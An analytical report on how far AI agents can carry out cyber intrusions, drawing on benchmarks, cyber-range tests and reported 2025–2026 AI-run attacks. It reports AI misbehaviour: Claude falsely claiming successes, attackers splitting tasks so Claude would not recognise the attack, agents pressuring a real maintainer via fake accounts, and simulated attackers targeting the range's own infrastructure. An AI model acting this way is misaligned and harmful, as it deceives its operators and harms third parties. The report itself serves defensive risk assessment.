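Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, show a similar jump on other tasks. One of its test suites consists of full attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex completed none of them. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%.

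Another suite tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but neither it nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top category, "Elite". The difficulty labels evidently don't match what is difficult for AI, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on easy challenges than on either.

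### How agents compare with people

RAND ran the same hacking challenges first with people and then with agents. In the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), participants had eight hours and access to AI chatbots. They ranged from novices to technical people with some security background. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and AI did not help them by a statistically significant amount.

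In the second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands by itself. With models from early 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included almost no security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to deal with frozen programs.

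The models in the second study were newer than the participants' chatbots from August 2025, and they could act on their own instead of only giving advice. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more. At least one model also benefited from what an earlier model had left behind on the target, so some of the times may be too short.

An expert might have needed only an hour or two to solve the challenges, so they weren't necessarily eight-hour tasks. RAND's result is stronger evidence about who can carry out attacks than about how long a task agents can complete. Someone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges that technically trained people failed to solve a year earlier.

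Competitions let researchers compare agents with more skilled people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran 12 combinations of models and agent software on new challenges from a live contest, so the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. The better agents beat most human teams in about a fifth of the running time. The best agent scored enough to place second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of $96.32.

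Some challenges that people found hard were easy for the agents, and vice versa. Agents had particular trouble with challenges that required a lot of back-and-forth with a running system. This is a problem for any task horizon, because two intrusions that each take a person ten hours could differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, depending on how much of the work is interactive.

The best comparison of agents and professionals on a live network is still the 2025 university test, in which ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several companies' models outscored nine. The agents reported more false alarms than the professionals and struggled with programs that require a mouse.

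The live network makes that test realistic, but Zero Energy is better evidence about long attacks because the agents had to reach a single distant goal.

### Which task lengths agents now reach

The results can be set against the estimated bands for real intrusions.

| Band | Longest dependent stretch | Total labour | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after access | 10 minutes to 2 hours | 10 minutes to 2 hours | Three-hour horizon in early 2026 |
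| Ransomware on a small network | 1–4 hours | 2–30 hours | The Last Ones, 6 of 10 attempts |
| Compromise of a hardened firm | 10–40 hours | 240–1,000 hours | Zero Energy, 12 of 12 runs |
| State campaign | 40–500 hours | 1,000–200,000 hours | None |

Agents could already complete tasks in the first band in early 2026. A model with a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and a steepness of 1 would succeed at a ten-minute task 95% of the time and at a two-hour task 61% of the time.

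The second band is probably within reach too. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, which is towards the upper end of the band's total labour, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how well an attack can be split. A ransomware group would still have to steal the data, destroy the backups and encrypt the machines, but these steps are fairly routine once it controls the network. The main doubt is that the range had no defenders, though many small companies also have nobody watching their network at night.

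For a hardened firm, the evidence is mixed. Zero Energy has the defences of such a firm, but the time a model spends on it doesn't show how long a person would need. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would correspond to a 15-hour task if the model worked at an expert's speed, and to a 46-hour task if it worked three times as fast. Both are far below the 240 hours at the bottom of the band. Human red teams spend many of those hours studying the company and avoiding detection, which the models didn't need to do.

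The result therefore suggests that agents can handle the longest technical stretch of such an attack, or at least the shorter end of it. It doesn't show whether they can carry out the whole operation against people who are looking for them, because the range was undefended.

No test result comes close to the fourth band. Irregular's unsolved Elite challenges suggest that GPT-6 Astra still can't find and exploit flaws in the best-protected products, which a state campaign may depend on. The limit could already be higher for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was nearly three times as fast on Zero Energy.

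### Agent running time next to dwell and breakout times

An agent's running time, unlike its horizon, is elapsed time, so it can be compared directly with the intrusion times that incident responders report. GPT-6.2 Astra's median running time of 15.4 hours is about 1/22 of the median dwell time of 14 days, and about a third of the two-day median that Sophos found on monitored networks. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours is only slightly less than the Sophos median.

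Fifteen hours is also about as long as an office is closed overnight. An agent that starts when the office closes at 6 p.m. would typically finish at about 9:30 the next morning. If the agents started on a Friday evening, a typical one would finish with most of the weekend left, and even GPT-6 Astra would finish by Sunday afternoon.

These comparisons assume that the agent is no easier to detect than the intruders in the dwell-time data. Those intruders often stayed undetected because they did nothing for days, whereas an agent that works for 15 hours without a break may produce more suspicious activity in one night than a person does in a week.

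A criminal breakout requires reaching only a second machine, while the agent's runs ended with control of the best-protected part of the network. The agent must have reached other machines much earlier. The 15.4 hours are 32 times the average breakout of 29 minutes, and the fastest run, at five hours and 18 minutes, is 11 times as long, but these ratios don't show that the agent is slower than criminals. A fairer comparison is with the median of 3.4 hours that criminals in Sophos' cases took to make their first attempt on the system that manages accounts, though this is only the time to an attempt, and most of those victims were small companies.

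On easier targets, agents can be much faster. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a simulation by Palo Alto Networks in which AI agents carried out an entire ransomware attack in about 25 minutes, less than the average breakout time. The company sells defences against such attacks and designed the simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how long an attack on an unfamiliar network would take. But together with Zero Energy, the simulation suggests that an agent's running time depends mostly on the target and can range from minutes to days.

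Cost is unlikely to hold attackers back. The Zero Energy runs cost about $10 per hour, compared with roughly $60 for a professional tester. The median run cost $168, which would pay a tester for less than three hours.

An attacker could also spend more to finish sooner. The fastest of the 12 runs cost about $50, so someone who started 12 copies at once and stopped them all when the first succeeded might pay around $600 and wait just over five hours instead of 15. If the network were monitored, though, 12 agents probing the same systems would give the defenders many more chances to notice.

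## What do intrusions run with AI agents show about pace?

AI agents have let small groups, and sometimes a single person, attack many organisations at once. There is less evidence that agents shorten individual intrusions, because most published times cover either a whole campaign or only part of an intrusion. But these cases involve real victims with staff who could respond, and the simulated networks had no such staff.

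### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to spy on about 30 organisations. It had discovered the campaign in mid-September. By its account, people chose the targets and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to collecting logins and sorting stolen data. People stepped in at a few points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scanning to exploitation. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

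*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US defence contractor Booz Allen, describes the campaign as conducted "almost entirely by AI". It's hard to infer pace from that, partly because it's unclear whether Anthropic's percentages count actions or hours. If they count hours, an attack that would have taken a person 20 hours now takes two to four hours of human work, and the same team could attack five to ten times as many organisations, even if no single attack finished sooner. Anthropic didn't publish start and end times for each victim, so nobody can compare these intrusions with ordinary dwell or breakout times.

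Claude also made false claims of success, reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

Several security researchers doubted that the campaign was as new as Anthropic suggested. Anthropic hadn't released the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, so outsiders couldn't look for the same activity in their own records. The sceptics also pointed to the ordinary hacking tools, the low success rate and Anthropic's interest in making its models look powerful. They saw Claude as a new way of running familiar automation. The number of targets doesn't prove that the campaign was new, since a state-backed team can attack 30 organisations without AI.

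Mandiant judged that the breaches of 2025 were not the direct result of AI. Both accounts can be right, because a few successful attacks would hardly show up in a year of Mandiant's investigations. Investigators may also miss AI use because, unlike Anthropic, they can't see the conversations with the model. They see the commands that ran on a victim's network and often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

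### Four days of attacks on Taiwan

Booz Allen also mentions suspected Chinese attackers who had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. This is almost certainly the attack on Taiwan that the Israeli AI company Dream disclosed that month. According to Dream's figures, reported in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records over four days in July. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* that the attackers also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

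Accounts differ on how much people were involved. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes a system that planned, corrected itself and adapted with minimal human steering. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed overseas hackers had used AI agents, but called the attack a "hybrid approach" that combined agents with conventional operations. Both sides have an interest in how the attack is described. Dream gains attention from discovering the first fully autonomous attack on a government. The ministry may prefer a less dramatic account, and AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that it said the affected bodies had "handled" the incident.

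SecureWorld counts 12 waves of attacks by up to eight agents over four days, an average of one wave every eight hours and nearly one cracked account per hour. One person couldn't keep up that pace without sleep, but a small team working in shifts could. The averages also don't show how long the agents took to get from the first account to the second machine, or to the personnel records.

The campaign's four days are about a thirtieth of the 122-day median dwell time for espionage. But spies usually stay because they want to keep reading the victim's files, so a short campaign may mean that the attackers wanted less or that defenders removed them. The four days may also cover only the part of the operation that Dream could see.

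### ARTEX and the attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a developer published ARTEX, a free tool intended for authorised security testing. The user types a goal in ordinary language, and multiple AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and other companies. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated November 13, reports that criminals and other attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare organisations and many other targets. The developer withdrew it on October 8, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

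The FBI reports that some attackers went from initial targeting to privileged access (control of an account with special rights) in under three hours, one of the few times available for part of an intrusion. People had to do little beyond setting the goal. The FBI also links ARTEX to the theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and to the compromise of a cloud backup service that exposed more than 2,250 of its customers. The number of customers is large mainly because they shared one supplier, so it isn't evidence of speed.

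The European Commission may have been another victim. Martin reported in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) that a spokesperson had confirmed an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and said the Commission detected the first signs on October 22. The Commission didn't name the tool, but the news outlet POLITICO reported that the EU institutions' computer emergency team had identified it as ARTEX.

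The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and leave requests, for more than ten days. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption doesn't show how long the intrusion lasted. By November 19, its investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. The public account begins with detection, so it gives neither a dwell time nor a breakout time. It also doesn't show how much people steered the agents.

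The New York Times reported on December 4 that officials suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). The tool reportedly let them target organisations in rapid succession, but the story gives no times. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) mentions "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026).

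Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to its November 24 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agency credits the agents with speed, thoroughness, quick learning from failure and low cost. Some attacks caused downtime, and others left a foothold for later use by agents or people, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

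This rise is compatible with the slow growth in newly exploited flaws earlier in the year, because that count leaves out further attacks through old ones. Investigators may also have become better at recognising these attacks. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's records, so an attack that looked ordinary in August might count as AI-assisted in November. (The "super intelligence" in the title is the FBI's term for AI agents of this kind, which run on widely available language models.)

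### One operator, dozens of targets

The best evidence that agents let attackers run more intrusions comes from operators who worked alone. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reports that one person ran 66 operations against government and industry targets in Asia over 16 days and reached 48 systems. If each operation had taken about eight hours of manual work, as the Lynx ransomware attack did, the total would have been 528 hours, more than the 384 hours in 16 days.

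An operator working eight hours a day would have had less than two hours for each operation. Many of these operations probably weren't full intrusions. Some may have stopped after a quick scan, and several of the 48 systems may belong to the same organisation. If the operations were all full intrusions, the agents must have done much of the work.

Comparing intrusions by calendar days can exaggerate the effect of an AI agent. In a smaller case, the security company Trend Micro found that a group using an AI agent compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025 and January 4, 2026. The agent helped at every stage from first access to movement between machines, and in some cases the group stole the data it wanted. The group compromised six times as many organizations in nine days as the Lynx intruder, who was idle for most of that time. Six attacks of eight hours each would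 take 48 hours, which one person could do by hand in nine days. The agent may still have made a large difference, because government networks may take more work and the eight hours exclude the effort of getting valid logins.

Other cases involve even more victims but much simpler work. A criminal used a group of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would average one every 11 seconds. The DFIR Report (2026) examined an AI-assisted operation that could scan millions of systems for one known flaw and had more than 900 confirmed compromises. Attackers ran mass scans long before AI agents existed, so the number of victims isn't a measure of what AI added. AI may have contributed more afterwards, when the operator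 had to sort the stolen logins and decide which were worth using.

Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another lone operator, who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it banned for misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and similarly found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated AI and other tools rather than for their technical skill. However, Anthropic sees only the users of its own models, and many attackers prefer other models.

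*Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an operator who sent instructions to an agent from a phone. The agent scouted targets, collected data and erased traces, and the operator had allowed it to run some potentially destructive commands without asking. An attacker who can check on an agent between other tasks spends fewer hours on each victim, but may also leave the agent waiting for hours until the next instruction, so an intrusion can take longer even though it requires less human labour.

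### Have individual intrusions become shorter?

Most of the times in these cases describe something other than a complete intrusion:

| Case | Reported by | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican government | Trend Micro | 9 calendar days | Attacks on six bodies |
| Taiwan | Dream | 4 days | The agents' campaign |
| Stolen credentials | The Hacker News | Under 6 hours | Thousands of credentials |
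| Asian governments and industry | VULONE | 16 days | 66 operations |
| ARTEX intrusions | FBI | Under 3 hours | Targeting to privileged access, in some cases |
| European Commission | Media reports | More than 10 days | Disruption of services |

Dividing a campaign's length by its number of targets gives the average length of an intrusion only if the operator ran them one at a time. In the VULONE case, 16 days divided by 66 operations is just under six hours. If the operator ran ten at a time, the average was closer to 58 hours, so the same totals fit both fast intrusions and slower ones run in parallel.

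The FBI's three-hour figure is the best evidence of speed. It covers the time from before the attacker was inside until the attacker had privileged access. Attackers in Sophos' cases took a median of 3.4 hours for a shorter part of the intrusion, from first access to their first attempt on the system that manages a company's accounts. This suggests that agents can be faster than the typical human attacker.

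But the FBI's figure applies only to "some intrusions", which may be the fastest ones, and the rights in question may cover one web application instead of a whole network. Human attackers have been as fast. The 2020 Ryuk attack took two hours, including the ransomware stage, and the Lynx intruder used a stolen password to reach the account server in ten minutes. Agents may be bringing ordinary attackers closer to the speed of the fastest people, but measuring by how much would require comparing AI-run and manual intrusions into similar companies.

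CISA and the FBI both describe attacks with agents as faster than ordinary ones, and they have probably seen far more cases than they have published. The FBI's December notice calls these attacks "significantly faster" than human activity but gives no figure. The agencies' descriptions are evidence of a real change, but "faster" may refer to how quickly an agent sends commands or retries failed ones. An agent that works ten times as fast for an hour and then waits two days for its operator hardly shortens the intrusion.

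Alarms are also less useful when an intrusion moves quickly. The National Cyber Security Centre considers these tools easy to detect because they make so much noise. The FBI agrees that they are noisy but adds that defenders have little time to react. If a security team needs four hours to investigate an alert, it will catch a person who takes three days but not an agent that finishes in three hours. The FBI therefore recommends that companies block stolen logins and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review those actions.

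### Did the attackers need agents with long horizons?

Most of the known attacks probably didn't require agents that could complete very long tasks. Many consisted largely of short, repeated jobs, such as testing logins. In the campaign that Anthropic reported, human operators supplied the overall plan and broke the work into small tasks, partly so that Claude wouldn't recognise the attack as a whole.

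Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models under evaluation also reached real systems in summer 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed logins.

The attackers' choice of models also suggests that they did not need the longest task horizons available. Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX that investigators examined. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents an attack as a security test. If attackers had needed longer horizons, more of them would presumably have paid for the leading American models or found ways around their safeguards.

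An agent with a horizon of a few minutes still might not have been enough. Earlier in the year, downloadable models were about four to six months behind the leading ones on narrow hacking tasks, and the leading ones already had three-hour horizons by then. A cheap model in autumn 2026 could therefore plausibly handle tasks of several hours, which would cover the estimated one to four hours of dependent work in a ransomware attack on a small network.

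The Taiwan case is the most likely exception. If the agents planned and adapted for four days with little human help, they sustained a long operation, even if each of the 12 waves was fairly short. If people chose the targets for each wave, as the ministry's description allows, the agents may never have had to work alone for more than a few hours. The total running time of 96 hours fits both accounts.

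The known cases may also overrepresent short, noisy attacks. VULONE, The DFIR Report and the researchers in the Kazakhstan-linked case all worked from servers that attackers had left exposed, so these attackers were careless. An agent that quietly spied on one company for months would be more likely to need a long task horizon and less likely to have been reported yet.

Some of the exposed servers contain records of what the operators told their agents and what the agents did next. Researchers could use these records to find the longest stretch of work between two human instructions and estimate how long a skilled person would need to do the same work. This would give a task length from a real intrusion, which calendar dates and victim counts cannot provide.

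## Which stages of an intrusion still hold attackers back?

No technical stage clearly holds back the best AI agents on networks that nobody monitors. These agents may still struggle to break into well-patched systems from outside, stay hidden from people looking for them, damage industrial equipment or turn access into money. The evidence on these harder stages is thinner, mainly because few tests include defenders.

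A bottleneck is a stage whose cost, required skill or failure rate limits the whole attack, so that speeding up the other stages changes little. For example, suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time at each of the first four stages of an attack and 20% of the time at the fifth. The whole attack succeeds about 16% of the time. Making the agent perfect at the first four stages raises that only to 20%, while doubling its success rate at the fifth raises it to about 33%.

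Average scores can hide a bottleneck. Booz Allen rates models with an index that averages two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far the model gets through seven stages of an intrusion. A model that scores 100 on one and zero on the other gets the same index as a model that scores 50 on both, even though the first model fails in any attack that requires both abilities.

### What each stage costs people

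*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's method for finding bottlenecks in attacks. It argues that the main risk from AI is that it will sharply cut the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive. It proposes tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

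The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Mandiant's incident records, and chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-days. They then identified the costly stages in each type and picked tests that target those stages. The last step is to run a model on the tests and estimate how much it would reduce the cost of each attack.

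Ten offensive security experts at Google helped to estimate the cost of each stage of 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. For each stage, they estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat the attackers' work without AI. The researchers converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that accounts for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

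The last column converts the dollars back into hours, assuming a 2,000-hour year:

| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 | 180 hours |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 | 830 hours |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 | 60 hours |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 | 80 hours |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 | 30 hours |
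| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 | 70 hours |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 | 2,100 hours |
| Actions on objectives, without SolarWinds | – | 11% | $16,500 | 70 hours |

SolarWinds was a 2020 espionage operation that reached many organisations through one software supplier. The total is about 1,300 hours if we use the lower figure for the last stage. That is near the bottom of the estimated range for a state campaign (1,000 to 200,000 hours), which seems reasonable because the list mixes state operations with large data thefts.

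If AI eliminated the labour in every other stage, a stage at the 10% cut-off would still limit the total reduction to a factor of ten. Eliminating the labour in weaponization would let the same team carry out about 1.6 times as many attacks, while doing the same for installation would save only 3% of the labour. Agents can now build some exploits for tens of dollars, so weaponization may have become much cheaper since the experts made their estimates.

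The estimates probably leave out much of the attackers' work. The experts had read detailed descriptions of the attacks, so they knew which approach had worked, while the attackers may have spent weeks on approaches that failed. The method also counts only effort and money, so a stage that takes an hour but usually gets the attacker caught would look easy.

DeepMind's model results are now out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, with at most 30 commands for each. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding discovery and identification, its best category, and 6% of those about exploiting flaws, its worst. Current agents are far better at exploitation. But Rodriguez and colleagues also said that AI evaluations pay too little attention to evasion and to keeping access, and that still seems true.

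### Finding a target and getting in

Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 historical cases, but it suits AI well. Much of it is reading public information and checking many systems for the same weakness, and both divide easily into short jobs. Attackers in Google's records had already used AI to research defence organisations, their staff and their systems. In the Taiwan campaign, agents mapped 21 government systems in four days.

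Technical reconnaissance is therefore probably no longer a bottleneck, and I would put moderate to high confidence on that.

 What remains is information that isn't online, such as who in a company can approve a payment over the phone.

Getting in is harder to judge because it depends heavily on the target. Attackers who couldn't write their own exploit code used to need someone else's, even for a publicly known flaw. Sperisen and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that novices with AI agents can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Since organisations take weeks to patch, getting in probably doesn't hold back attackers who don't care whom they hit (moderate confidence).

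Gaining initial access probably still holds attackers back when the target is a particular, well-patched organisation (low to moderate confidence). GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges in finding unknown flaws. The Zero Energy runs don't show whether models can break in from outside, because the models started with a connection to the network and a router mistake let them skip its outer defences.

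Attackers can also get in by voice phishing, in which they phone an employee and talk them into giving access. This is how 11% of the intrusions in *M-Trends 2026* began. A call takes minutes, so a longer task horizon would hardly help. The hard part is gaining a stranger's trust, and a suspicious employee may report the call.

There is little evidence on whether AI agents can carry out voice phishing in real intrusions. The fake video that Sophos verified did not fool its recipient. Agents will at least try to manipulate people, though. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. No harm resulted. Voice phishing probably remains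 a bottleneck for attackers who rely on AI alone, but this is a low-confidence judgment.

### Spreading through the network

The evidence on AI is strongest for spread, the stage that cyber ranges mostly test. The leading models now reliably take over simulated company networks, including a hardened one, when nobody responds. We can therefore be highly confident that spread no longer holds them back on such networks.

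Those ranges had no cloud services, but AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of agents on a copy of AISI's own cloud platform that held no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step way to reach other users' data, at a cost of less than £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

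Cheaper models are less reliable. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model, on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and finished the range in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2 averaged 11.

One success in ten may be enough if attempts are cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's figures for the cost of a 100-million-token range attempt: about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attempt with Kimi K3 cost as much as one with GLM-5.2, ten would cost $460, less than eight hours of a professional tester's time. On a real network, though, defenders could notice any of the nine failed attempts.

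### How detection limits repeated attempts

A simple probability model shows how much those chances matter. Each attempt on a network succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, the defenders catch it with probability d and shut the attacker out permanently. If they don't catch it, the attacker tries again.

Call the chance of eventual success S. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails unnoticed, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is back at the start:

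S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Success per attempt | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| p = 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| p = 0.9 | 99% | 95% | 91% |

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.5, an attacker targeting one particular organisation will probably fail, but an attacker who tries 100 independent targets can expect 18 victims. Detection can therefore hold back a spy who needs a specific target much more than a criminal who will take any victim.

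Detection also doesn't raise the criminal's computing cost per victim in this model. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the criminal needs ten attempts per victim on average, whatever the value of d. Ten attempts cost $850 at $85 each, or about $12 at $1.19 each. A higher d makes the criminal use up more targets, which matters only if targets are scarce or getting caught has other consequences, such as losing servers and accounts.

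*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) makes a similar economic argument. Skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools on thousands. Agents could make tailored attacks on ordinary targets profitable even at low success rates. The argument assumes criminals limited mainly by labour, so it applies less to spies with a specific target.

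The model makes several strong assumptions:

- The chance of success is the same on every attempt. In reality, agents fail at some tasks every time, so retrying helps less than the formula implies.
- Defenders stay equally alert. An unexplained alarm may make them more likely to catch the next attempt.
- Targets are independent. Security firms share what they learn, so one failed attack can warn other companies.
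- Attempts take no time, so the owner never patches the flaw in between.
- Defenders only catch failures.

The last assumption matters most for strong agents. If defenders catch each attempt with probability d, including those that would otherwise have succeeded, the chance of eventual success becomes p(1 − d) / (p + d(1 − p)). With d = 0.5, it falls from 67% to 33% when p = 0.5, and from 95% to 47% when p = 0.9. When agents rarely fail, catching only failed attempts gives little protection, so security depends mainly on stopping attempts that would otherwise succeed.

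### What happens when someone defends the network

Agents often leave detectable signs of their activity, but defenders need the right monitoring to notice them. In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other credentials. When agents acted against real organisations in July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That hour excludes the time before discovery, so it doesn't measure dwell time.

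The most relevant tests put AI attackers against AI defenders. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the defender cleaned up malware, tightened the firewall, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and fully contained the attack after 48 minutes. That would be fast enough to stop an attack that takes hours, as the Zero Energy runs did, but too slow to prevent an average criminal breakout.

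Another defender, running on the model alias2-mini, detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, roughly ten times as fast as a defender running on Opus 4.6 in the same scenario. The attacker still took control of the main account server after one hour and 44 minutes, because the defender hadn't changed the stolen passwords, had left the monitoring on its default settings and had locked itself out. In this case, early detection did not increase d, the chance of removing the attacker in the model above.

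When they were blocked, some attackers targeted the infrastructure that ran the simulation. A real attacker might similarly move to a supplier or a backup system, so blocking one route doesn't always end the attempt.

A defender can also do too much. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports on 134 contests between automated attackers and defenders, some with simulated employees using the network. The score counted both attack damage and a penalty for the defender's own actions. The defender that kept attack damage lowest didn't get the best score, because its actions drew the largest penalty.

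These results don't show how an agent would fare against a good human security team. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations to include active defenders but note that such tests are expensive and that their results depend on the defenders' skill. Avoiding detection is probably the main remaining technical bottleneck in well-defended networks, but confidence in this conclusion is low because the attackers and defenders in these few tests may not resemble real ones.

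### Industrial systems

Attacks on power stations or factories require knowledge of the particular equipment, and sometimes a way to reach machines that have no internet connection. An attacker may also want to rehearse on the same hardware, since a mistake could trigger a safe shutdown and reveal the intrusion. More capable AI agents can study manuals and write code, but they can't obtain the hardware or carry a device into a plant.

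Causing industrial damage is probably still a bottleneck for attackers, though confidence in this is low. AI agents have completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, in a minority of attempts, but the range had no active defenders, and one simulated plant can't represent the variety of real ones.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers AI-powered malware likely to hit the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*. The forecast isn't strong evidence about attackers' skill with industrial equipment, because criminals may not need to reach that equipment. Ransomware in an energy company's office systems could fit the forecast.

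### Turning access into money or intelligence

The labour needed for the last stage varies enormously. If the DeepMind averages cover all 13 cases, SolarWinds alone accounts for about $6.6 million of labour in this stage, or 13 years of one person's work, while the other 12 cases average about 70 hours. Spying on many organisations at once produces far more material than a small team can read.

AI could reduce this work. Google's records include attackers who used AI to pick out sensitive documents in large collections and to automate the extraction of data from email accounts. Zhuo and colleagues argue that agents could also tailor extortion to each victim, which used to cost too much and led criminals to rely on generic methods such as ransomware. But this is a prediction, and agents still misjudge what they find. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude presented public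 information as a discovery.

Sorting stolen data is probably ceasing to be a bottleneck, but getting paid probably remains one (moderate confidence in both), because the victim has to decide to pay. Nevada refused, and greater hacking ability would not necessarily have changed that. A victim who negotiates may need days to consult lawyers and insurers, and has to believe that the criminals will keep their side of the deal.

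### Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

Martin argues that attackers usually know whether something worked, because an exploit either runs or doesn't, and that automated tools do well with such clear feedback. Defenders, in this account, often have no equivalent signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence.

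Ellis (2026) had made a similar case in April in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, arguing that an attacker's AI doesn't need approval for changes or a budget for the next financial year, while defenders have to protect old machines they can't easily update.

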